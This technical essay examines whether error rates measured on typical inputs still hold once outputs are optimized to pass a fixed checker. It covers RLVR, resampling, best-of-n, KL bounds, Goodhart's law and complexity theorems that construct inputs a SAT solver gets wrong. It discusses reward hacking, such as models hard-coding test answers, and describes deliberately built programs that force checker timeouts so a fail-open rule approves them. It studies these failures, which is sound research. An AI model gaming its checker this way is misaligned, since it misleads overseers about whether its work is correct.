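# Optimizing outputs to pass a fixed checker, and whether typical-case statistics still apply

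## What a checker can answer, and who chooses its inputs

A checker, or verifier, is a program, a model or a person that accepts or rejects a submitted output. A compiler checks a program for type errors, a proof assistant such as Lean checks a mathematical proof step by step, and a test suite runs code on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For decades, people mostly used checkers on finished human work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses them to train language models. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. A cruder method, which needs no training, is to sample a thousand candidate programs from a model and keep whichever one passes.

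Optimizing outputs to pass a checker changes the inputs the checker receives. Programmers mostly try to write programs that work, and the checker catches or misses the mistakes they happen to make, whereas a search for passing outputs is designed to find whatever passes. It is an open question whether an error rate measured on programmers' work still holds for the results of such a search. This matters in practice because the measured rates are usually the only ones available.

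An artifact is anything submitted for approval, such as a program, proof, plan or answer. The optimizer is any process that looks for artifacts the checker will accept, through repeated sampling, training or deliberate search. Optimization pressure is how far this process moves submissions from what they would have been without it. A checker is fixed if nobody changes it during the search. The optimizer needs no intentions or inside knowledge of the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which examines flawed reward checkers, assumes a search process without access to the checker's source code; repeated reward feedback is enough to guide the search.

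### Four outputs and two rules

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. The context includes the goal, and the score may be a yes or no, a number or a probability distribution. Four outputs matter for decisions about approval, and one small example can illustrate them all.

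Suppose someone submits a program that reads 64 bits of input, along with the claim that no input makes it crash. The checker accepts if it finds a proof of the claim and rejects if it finds an input that causes a crash. If it reaches its time or memory limit before finding either, the result is a timeout. If it stops early and reports that its methods can neither confirm nor refute the claim, the result is unknown.

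When a checker times out or returns "unknown", whoever set up the approval process decides what happens to the artifact. They can use a fail-open rule, which accepts artifacts without a verdict, or a fail-closed rule, which rejects them. A software team with a release deadline has a reason to prefer fail-open, because one slow analysis could block everyone's work under a fail-closed rule.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a flawed artifact and complete if it never rejects a correct one. A test suite that tries a thousand inputs and rejects only when it observes a crash is complete for the no-crash claim but not sound, because the program may crash on an untested input. A checker that accepts only after finding a valid proof is sound, provided the proof is about the real program. Adding a fail-open rule, which accepts when the proof search runs out of time, makes the whole procedure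 unsound, because it then approves any crashing program whose search times out. A fail-closed rule, which rejects in that case, keeps the procedure sound but makes it incomplete, because some crash-free programs are also too hard to analyze in time.

A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts a flawed artifact. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* writes this as $A(c)=1$ and $T(c)=0$, where $A$ is the checker's acceptance of an output $c$ and $T$ is the output's true correctness. Papers on RLVR usually call this a "false positive", but users of bug-finding tools often use that term for the reverse, a false alarm about a correct program, which is a good reason to avoid it. The false-acceptance rate, $\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{flawed})$, is the share of flawed artifacts that the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct artifacts that it rejects.

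Measuring $\rho^+$ requires knowing which outputs are correct, and this is seldom known for large numbers of outputs, so researchers substitute a stricter checker or a human reader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes that its strict checker's false-acceptance rate of zero applies only to the cases generated for the experiment. Researchers also choose the standard of correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in RLVR, points out that a right answer based on faulty steps counts as a false acceptance if the reward is supposed to track valid reasoning.

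The same review separates execution-based checkers, which run the response against unit tests or through Lean, from model-based checkers, which use a language model to compare the response with a reference answer. A language model asked for a judgment nearly always returns one, so almost all of its errors are wrong verdicts, whereas a program that searches for proofs can fail visibly by returning nothing.

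### Why the no-crash claim is lopsided

A single crashing input refutes the claim that the program never crashes, and anyone can check this by running the program on that input. Confirming the claim by trial means running all $2^{64}$ inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion runs per second. A checker can also reason about the program, and for many programs a short argument is enough. For example, code that never divides, never accesses memory outside fixed bounds and always halts has few remaining ways to crash. But no known method gives every crash-free program a short proof that it never crashes.

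Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has names for both kinds of question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does some input crash this program?" is in NP if the program always finishes in a reasonable number of steps (formally, polynomial in the length of the input), and the certificate is the crashing input. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate, such as "Is this program free of crashes?"

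The crash question is also as hard as any question in NP. For any logical formula built from true-or-false variables, one can write a program that reads a value for each variable, evaluates the formula, and divides by zero if the result is true. This program crashes on some input exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, SAT, to which every other problem in NP reduces. Programs that try to solve it are called SAT solvers. SMT solvers extend them to numbers, arrays and other theories, and many program checkers use one or the other.

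A checker that is both fast and correct on every program of this kind would therefore solve SAT quickly. That would prove P = NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Short, quickly checkable proofs for every crash-free program would prove NP = coNP. Whether either equation holds is an open question, and most complexity theorists think both are false. For programs with no bound on their running time, Alan Turing's work in the 1930s rules out any algorithm that always halts with the right answer.

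All this concerns the worst case, and two mistakes are common in applying it. One is to overstate how hard the worst case is. Until October 2026, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause, needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, found by an internal Claude model and formalized in Lean. Older arguments need to be reread with this in mind. For instance, Yao argues in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that checking whether an AI system's error rate is below a safety threshold is coNP-complete (as hard as anything in coNP), and that verification therefore takes exponential time. CoNP-completeness never implied exponential time, even assuming P ≠ NP, and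 the hypothesis people usually used to support the exponential-time claim has now been refuted.

The refutation did not improve practical solvers. OpenAI announced its own subexponential algorithm on 26 October, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size. Opinion on P versus NP also changed little. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November.

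The other mistake is to assume that worst-case hardness makes ordinary cases hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about. A hard instance is an input on which a given algorithm errs or takes far longer than usual, and there can be infinitely many hard instances even if people rarely encounter one.

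*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) sets out the theory that makes this precise. The theory pairs each problem with a distribution over its inputs, and an algorithm is good on average if its bad inputs have small probability under that distribution. Bad inputs are those on which an always-correct algorithm is slow or an always-fast algorithm is wrong. An algorithm can be slow on some inputs as long as longer running times are correspondingly rarer. The theory cannot offer the same guarantee under every distribution at once, because good-on-average algorithms for all NP problems under all distributions would imply P = NP.

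Engineers use the same idea when they report typical-case statistics. Suppose a team runs its checker on 10,000 programs from public repositories and gets a verdict within a minute on 97% of them. That figure depends on the repositories as much as on the checker. If the team instead uses programs that a search selected for passing the checker, the 97% puts no bound on the new percentage.

### Timeouts, unknown results and unmodeled cases

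A checker is weak in three regions, and they do different things to an approval decision.

Timeouts are the easiest to produce on purpose. A larger version of the program could read two 1,024-bit numbers, multiply them, and crash if the product equals a particular 2,048-bit constant in the code. Whoever made the constant by multiplying two primes already knows an input that causes the crash. The checker has to recover the primes from their product, and no practical method for this is publicly known, so it times out. A fail-open rule then approves a program that its submitter knows how to crash, while a fail-closed rule rejects it along with any honestly submitted programs that contain similarly difficult arithmetic.

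A checker returns "unknown" when it reaches the limits of its method, which can happen within a second. Suppose a program works with whole numbers of unlimited size and crashes when they satisfy some polynomial equation. Checking whether it can crash then means determining whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can do that for every equation. An SMT solver may try several techniques and then report "unknown". More time might not help, as it might after a timeout, but the same fail-open or fail-closed rule applies.

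An unmodeled case is a kind of error that the checker's specification, or its model of the world, does not represent. A classic example is code that computes the midpoint of a list as (low + high)/2. A checker that treats integers as unlimited in size can prove that the result always lies between low and high, and accept the code. That proof is valid for unlimited integers, but on a machine with 32-bit integers the sum can overflow and turn negative, and the program then tries to read a list entry that does not exist.

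Such gaps are common in physical tasks. Wan and colleagues grant that rule-based and formal checkers can give strong guarantees, but only where the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its dynamics represent the task accurately. For example, one rule requires a gripper to close within 0.25 m of the table. A gripper that closes at 0.1 m easily satisfies this rule, even if it is holding nothing. In mathematics, the gap can arise when a theorem is translated into code. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about faulty translation, because Lean may then verify a different theorem from the intended one.

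Timeouts and unknown results appear in the checker's output, so an operator can count them, notice a rise and change the rule. An unmodeled case appears as an ordinary acceptance, so neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed rule applies. A bug in the checker's code can have the same effect.

More training data of the same kind does not generally expose these acceptances. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes training against a fixed verifier and derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the observations available during RLVR are in general insufficient to detect accepted errors, and turns to audits for separate evidence about correctness. The errors may be obvious in particular training runs, but this cannot be relied on.

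### The claim, and what speaks against it

The claim is that artifacts optimized to pass a fixed checker concentrate among the inputs it handles worst, where it times out, returns unknown, or relies on an incomplete model. If so, statistics gathered beforehand on typical cases may predict little about what a strong optimizer submits.

Worst-case theory can show that bad inputs exist, but not that the optimizer can reach them or gain from doing so. The optimizer can exploit a false acceptance if it can produce the trigger often enough to learn it. A model that guesses numbers at random has no realistic chance of triggering the crash behind the 2,048-bit constant, but a submitter who starts with the primes can do it easily.

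The optimizer's gain from a timeout depends on the approval rule. With fail-open rewards, a model that drifts into writing convoluted programs is rewarded every time the checker times out, whether or not the program is correct. Timeouts earn nothing under fail-closed rewards, so optimization favors either correct programs or incorrect ones that the checker accepts without warning, whichever the search finds sooner.

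The claim also depends on whether checker errors behave like noise. *Checking the Checkers* analyzes the case where the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Errors then only weaken the training signal, multiplying it by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With error rates $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the signal keeps 70% of its strength. Under that assumption, all flawed answers are equally likely to pass, so optimization doesn't favor any particular flaw. The claim therefore requires the assumption to fail, with some kinds of flawed answer passing nearly always and others almost never.

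One objection is that typical-case statistics may still roughly apply, because current optimizers start from models trained on human writing and stay close to human-like outputs. An approver can also refuse every artifact for which the checker times out or returns an unknown result, and can require the submitter to supply a proof, which is much easier to check than to find. Neither measure helps with cases the specification leaves out, because a valid proof about the wrong specification still passes.

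## How selection raises the share of rare checker failures

Even if a checker rarely errs, most of the work it passes can be flawed. Suppose a language model writes programs and a checker with a time limit examines them. The model usually writes a correct program for an ordinary task, but for a very hard task, only one draft in 10,000 is correct.

| Share of drafts | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
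| Correct and accepted | 60% | 0.01% |
| Flawed and rejected | 36.9% | 96.89% |
| Timeout | 3% | 3% |
| Flawed but accepted | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Resampling until something passes

Under a fail-closed rule, 60.1% of drafts pass on the ordinary task, and 0.1/60.1 of these, or 0.17%, are flawed. A developer who keeps drawing drafts until one passes spends more time but has the same 0.17% chance of ending up with a flawed draft, because the draws are independent and the first draft to pass is like any other passing draft.

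On the hard task the same procedure gives 0.1/0.11, or 91%. The checker makes mistakes as often as before, but almost no drafts are correct. (The table holds false acceptances at 0.1% of all drafts. Holding the false-acceptance rate $\rho^+$ constant instead would raise the share slightly, because nearly every draft is now flawed.) If the developer lets timeouts through, they make up 4.8% of what passes on the ordinary task and 96% on the hard one.

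Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct output when someone draws $N$ drafts and submits a random one of those that pass:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Let $a$ be the chance that a draft is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that the checker accepts it. On the hard task under a fail-closed rule, $a = 0.0001$ and $s = 0.0011$. A thousand drafts then produce a correct submission 6% of the time, a flawed one 61% of the time, and nothing 33% of the time. Drawing more drafts makes an empty result less likely, but the chance of a correct submission never rises above $a/s$, which is about 9%.

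Most published error rates mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose one task in ten is hard. If the model gets a single attempt at each task, 0.18% of accepted programs are flawed, since nearly all of them come from ordinary tasks. If the developer uses the same model, checker and tasks but resamples every task until something passes, a tenth of the accepted programs come from hard tasks and the flawed share rises fifty-fold, to 9.2%.

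Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect with real code. Their checker was the set of unit tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, and they judged correctness with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+. Wrong acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the easy problems dropped out after a few tries. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference. When they counted the harm of a wrong acceptance as four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the computation used. Some of the accepted programs failed on kinds of input that the tests left out. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, turned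 decimals into integers, and HumanEval's tests for that problem contained only integers.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests and got 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had found that programs accepted from weaker models are more often wrong. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the share of wrong programs that are accepted, and the second is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o gets 90% of its programs right and Vicuna 10%, and every correct program passes. Then 3.3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of Vicuna's. But using the $\rho^+$ measured on Vicuna's programs for GPT-4o would understate GPT-4o's rate by a factor of about twenty, even before any optimization against the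 tests.

Checking each output several times helps only if the errors are random. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed with at least six judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that rate by a quarter. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models ranked 128 of their own candidate solutions. Extra checking made the rankings more stable but left some wrong solutions above correct ones. The paper extrapolates that this systematic bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows.

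### When the search favors the weak region

Resampling treats all accepted drafts alike. A developer might instead draw $n$ drafts and keep the fastest program that passes. Suppose the flawed programs that pass are also the fastest, because they skip part of the work. This procedure, called best-of-$n$ sampling, then returns a flawed program whenever the batch contains one. If such programs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of drafts, the chance is

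$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which is 63% for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1000$. This is on the ordinary task, where plain resampling returned a flawed program 0.17% of the time.

Researchers usually measure how far a search has moved a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$ and $\pi(y)$ its probability after the search, then

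$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

An output that has become ten times as likely contributes $\log 10$ multiplied by its new probability. The total is zero when no output's probability has changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Moving all probability into a region of original probability $\varepsilon$ requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Multiplying the probability of each output in the region by $1/\varepsilon$ achieves this minimum, because the ratio in the formula is then the same for all of them. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the minimum divergence is 6.9 nats. For a region a thousand times rarer, it is 13.8 nats, only twice as much, so rarity is weak protection against a search that can find the region.

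For best-of-$n$, many papers gave the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats at $n = 1000$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a reward that favors 1. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ returns 1 nearly every time, but the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the divergence for a score that only distinguishes the 0.1% region from everything else. At $n = 1000$ the divergence is then 3.7 nats, although 63% of the outputs come from the region.

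### When training drifts toward it

Training can shift a model toward outputs that the checker misjudges only if the model produces some of them, they receive more reward than outputs that do the task properly, and that reward reaches the optimizer.

Whether selection can find a rare flaw depends partly on how many drafts are produced. A training run with 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems produces 160,000 drafts. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of drafts will turn up about 160 times, while a one-in-a-billion flaw almost certainly won't appear.

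How much selection raises the share of rare failures also depends on how the search works. Suppose the flaw requires 20 particular choices in a row, each with probability one half. About one complete draft in a million contains it, so 200 drafts have a 0.02% chance of including it. But if the checker scores partial work and scores each of those choices higher, a search that tries ten candidates per step, 200 in total, makes all 20 choices with probability 98%. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that selecting step by step can be exponentially faster than selecting among finished outputs, but that small scoring errors can compound over a long output. Their remedy lets the search undo earlier steps. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, warn that beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions,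 can send every solution into the same wrongly approved region.

Deliberate search can find even rarer failures. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradient-based search to find token sequences that a reward model, a network trained to score answers, rates highly. The highest-rated sequence had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under the language model Llama 2-chat, far too low to find by sampling, but the search took only eight hours. Making Llama 2-chat produce this sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so training with a KL penalty provides almost no incentive to produce it.

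It is less obvious whether outputs in this region get more reward than correct answers, since a pass/fail checker rewards a false acceptance and a correct answer equally. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers reinforcement learning that maximizes a pass/fail reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution produced by resampling until acceptance, so the flawed share on the ordinary task would stay at 0.17%.

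This result assumes that the optimizer can raise the probability of each correct output separately. In practice a model often has to commit to an approach before it can tell whether the approach will work. Suppose it can choose between an honest attempt, which passes 60% of the time, and a trick that always passes, such as hard-coding the answers to the tests. If it starts by using the trick in a share $\varepsilon$ of drafts and training can change only the choice of approach, the best policy has

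$$\frac{P(\text{trick})}{P(\text{honest})}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the trick's advantage in average reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the model uses the trick in 5% of drafts on the ordinary task, where $\Delta = 0.4$. On the hard task honest attempts almost never pass, $\Delta$ is nearly 1, and the share is 96%.

An output can gain an advantage from what the checker doesn't model, even without tricking it. If a quality takes effort and the checker ignores it, dropping that quality frees effort for what the checker rewards. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a finite set of measured qualities must underinvest in the unmeasured ones.

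The optimizer must also receive a reward it can learn from. Timeouts under a fail-closed rule don't provide one, and neither do false acceptances scattered at random, because they share no feature that the next draft could repeat. Training experiments with planted errors have measured how often a trigger must appear and how large its advantage must be.

### Goodhart's law

All of this is a special case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Scott Garrabrant wrote in his 2018 essay "Optimization Amplifies" that optimization magnifies slight differences between the stated goal and the intended one, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats the point. Garrabrant and David Manheim distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, three of which matter most for checkers.

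Regressional Goodhart comes from imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to handle because Bayes' rule can correct for it. The 0.17% and 91% in the worked example are such corrections, and calculating them requires only the error rates and the share of correct drafts.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the correlation between score and quality was observed. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but misrank strange ones with very high scores. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for this if its error rate was measured on ordinary answers.

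*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as the form in which someone tries to game the measure. A submitter who multiplies two primes to build a program that the checker cannot analyze is gaming the measure, and it doesn't matter how rarely ordinary programmers write such code. In causal Goodhart, the remaining form, raising the measure does nothing for the goal because the two were never causally linked.

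A related effect, the optimizer's curse, needs only random error. Suppose 1,000 drafts are equally good and a scorer adds unbiased noise to each score. On average, the highest score will exceed the true quality by about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten drafts. The winning draft is as good as the others, so the only harm is that its quality is overestimated. Selection does more serious harm only when the errors favor worse drafts. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse" and argues that even weak optimization triggers it.

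The harm from optimization depends on how extreme the errors can get. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no gain in true value. These policies very occasionally produce an output with an enormous error, which raises the average reward while leaving nearly all behavior unchanged. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

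El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage, and show that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both are light-tailed, but also construct a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimization occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "catastrophic" to mean that the true goal falls without limit, a harsher case than Kwa and colleagues use the word for. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases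 in the probability of rare outputs. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this rules out the unlimited inflation that KL permits.

These theorems give little assurance about pass/fail checkers. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward that never exceeds 1 prevents the catastrophic case, but the hard task had such a reward, and 91% of its accepted programs were flawed. The guarantee for light-tailed errors doesn't apply either, because it requires true value to be unbounded and independent of error. Here an output is either right or wrong, so its value is bounded, and only flawed outputs can be falsely accepted, so error depends on value.

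### What an earlier error rate still bounds

A typical-case rate keeps some force while the search is small. If a share $\varepsilon$ of unoptimized drafts has a certain flaw, best-of-$n$ returns a draft with that flaw at most $n\varepsilon$ of the time, whatever score it uses, because the batch contains $n\varepsilon$ such drafts on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$:

| Drafts ($n$) | Upper bound ($n\varepsilon$) | Chance if the score always favors the flaw |
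|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | none | 99.995% |

With ten drafts, the earlier measurement guarantees a flaw rate of at most 1%, but with a thousand it gives no useful bound. Iyengar proves a similar result for resampling, where success falls by at most $N$ times the average false-acceptance rate compared with a checker that never accepts flawed work. With a small budget, resampling therefore does almost as well as it would with that checker.

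The $n\varepsilon$ bound applies to searches that draw complete drafts independently from the model on which $\varepsilon$ was measured. The step-by-step search above exceeds it, finding a one-in-a-million flaw 98% of the time with 200 tries. A trained model has no $n$ to count, and a limit on KL divergence constrains rare flaws only loosely. One nat can raise a flaw from 0.1% of outputs to 22%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter limit, on the average factor by which the new policy's outputs have become more probable. By its formula, a limit of 10 allows the same flaw to reach at most 9.6% of outputs, but a limit of 1,000 allows 100%.

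*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version of this contrast. However little information a proxy reward carries about the true reward, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. With the same amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, unless that amount is astronomical. The theorem does not give a practical test for whether a particular system will improve on the status quo or cause a catastrophe.

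An obvious way to find out is to run small searches and extrapolate, but Dorner and colleagues prove that this generally fails. They study checkers that return a score, where the user chooses the threshold for acceptance. The ROC curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted, $T$, against the share of flawed outputs accepted, $F$, as the threshold varies. Small searches depend mostly on loose thresholds, at the top right of the curve. Very large ones depend on its slope at the origin, $T'(0)$, where only the highest-scoring outputs pass. If a model is right with probability $\pi$, and $T$ starts from zero, the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-$n$ approaches

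$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi+(1-\pi)}.$$

For a model that is right half the time, a slope of 9 gives 90% accuracy, a slope of 1 gives 50%, and a slope of 0 gives zero. A small sample contains too few top-scoring outputs to reveal the slope. Any accuracy observed up to a given budget is consistent with some checkers whose accuracy ends at zero and others whose accuracy ends at 100%. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy cannot fall as the search grows, but it may stop improving at any point. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, two checkers of different sizes gave the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracy with more.

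Forecasts can do better when the selection rule is simple and someone has labeled a pilot sample. Iyengar used pilots of 8 to 64 drafts per problem to predict the success rate of resampling with up to 8,192 drafts on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The average error was 2.1 percentage points. The checker was a fixed set of public tests, and the method submitted a random passing program, so selection never favored one kind of accepted flaw over another. In a test with software repairs, where the system submitted the highest-scoring candidate, the average error was 3.3 points over a range of only 16 attempts, twice that of a simple fitted curve.

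## What complexity theory proves about inputs chosen against a fixed solver

A search that samples drafts from a model finds inputs the checker gets wrong only as often as the model produces them. Someone who has the checker's code may not need to sample. In *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case...*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved this for SAT solvers. Given the code of any efficient algorithm that fails to solve SAT, one can efficiently construct at most three formulas such that the algorithm is wrong on at least one of them.

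"Efficient" means running in at most polynomial time in the input length $n$, such as $n^3$ steps. Any solver counts as efficient if its user stops it after $n^3$ steps and treats a timeout as a "no". If P ≠ NP, every such solver makes mistakes at infinitely many input lengths, so the theorem applies to all of them.

### Computing a solver's errors from its code

The proof starts with a procedure for exposing contradictions in the solver's answers. Suppose the solver returns "yes, satisfiable" for a formula $F$ that contains a variable $a$. Setting $a$ to false gives a simpler formula $F_0$, and setting it to true gives $F_1$. $F$ is satisfiable exactly when $F_0$ or $F_1$ is, so a question about one formula reduces to questions about simpler ones. This property of SAT is called self-reducibility. If the solver returns "no" for both $F_0$ and $F_1$, at least one of its three answers is wrong.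 Otherwise, the procedure continues with a simpler formula that got a "yes" and fixes the next variable. After the last variable, it has a complete assignment, which it checks by substituting the values into $F$.

The whole procedure, called the search here, can end in three ways. It can find a satisfying assignment, which proves that the formula is satisfiable. It can stop immediately because the solver returned "no" for the original formula. Or it can reach a contradiction and output the formulas involved. It outputs three formulas if the contradiction appears midway. It outputs only one if the solver returned "yes" at every step but the final assignment fails, because the solver has then returned "yes" for a false formula with no variables.

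The next step is to write a formula about the search itself. For a given length $n$, consider the statement

$$\exists x \in \{0,1\}^n:\ x \text{ is satisfiable, but the search finds no assignment for } x.$$

This statement is in NP. The certificate is $x$ together with a satisfying assignment, and anyone can check it by substituting the assignment and running the search on $x$. The simpler statement, "the solver errs on some formula of length $n$", might not be in NP, because the solver might err only by calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, and unsatisfiability has no known short certificate. Replacing the solver with the search removes errors of this kind.

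The Cook–Levin theorem translates any statement in NP into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. Call the resulting formula $\Phi_n$, and suppose the search does miss some satisfiable formula of length $n$, so that $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable. Running the search on $\Phi_n$ then has three possible results:

- The search runs into a contradiction, and the solver is wrong about one of the formulas involved.
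- The solver returns "no" for $\Phi_n$, which is an error, because $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable.
- The search finds an assignment for $\Phi_n$. This assignment spells out a particular satisfiable formula $x$ that the search misses. Running the search on $x$ cannot succeed, so either the solver wrongly returns "no" for $x$, or the search runs into a contradiction.

The solver therefore either misjudges the formula that describes its own failures or helps to find one of them.

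Most SAT solvers return an assignment whenever they answer "yes". For solvers that do this and otherwise return "don't know", Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, gives a shorter version of the proof that produces one formula instead of three. At infinitely many lengths, this formula is satisfiable but the solver returns "don't know". The divide-by-zero program built from it therefore crashes on some input, and a fail-open rule approves the program because there is no verdict.

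Gutfreund and colleagues point out that an attacker using their procedure cannot confirm that it has found an error, since the solver might make none at the chosen length. They asked for a procedure that also outputs a satisfying assignment, which would prove the error. Vereshchagin cites later work that achieves this if NP has no efficient randomized algorithms. Under that assumption, every efficient solver has a corresponding generator that works at infinitely many lengths. At those lengths, the generator almost always outputs a satisfiable formula with a satisfying assignment, and the solver fails to find a satisfying assignment at least two-thirds of the time.

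These procedures use the solver's code, whereas a model in training usually receives only verdicts. Gutfreund and colleagues mention a result by Albert Atserias that is closer to the training case. He showed how to generate formulas that are hard for any given small circuit by querying the circuit, without looking inside it.

### A distribution for each solver

A distribution is samplable if some efficient randomized program generates it. The theorem yields such a distribution through a generator that runs the procedure for two suitable lengths, collects up to six formulas of the required length, and picks one at random. A deterministic solver then errs with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths. For randomized solvers, the original paper guarantees an error rate of only 3%. Vereshchagin raised this guarantee to just under a third, using a generator whose formulas may vary in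 length.

Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that heuristics for NP-hard problems are always tied to particular distributions. If P ≠ NP, no efficient solver can do well on every distribution that an efficient program can generate. A solver's success rate on one collection of formulas may therefore hold for a particular new source, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

The order of the quantifiers limits what an attacker gains from this. The theorem has the form

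$$\forall\,\text{solver}\ \ \exists\,\text{distribution}, \qquad\text{not}\qquad \exists\,\text{distribution}\ \ \forall\,\text{solver}.$$

Replacing the solver may therefore make the attacker's generator useless, so the attacker has to start again with the new code. Running ten different solvers and taking the first answer doesn't prevent the attack, because the combination is itself a fixed solver and also has a distribution of inputs on which it performs badly. Cryptography needs a stronger guarantee, because anyone who publishes an encryption key must draw it from a single distribution that defeats every efficient algorithm.

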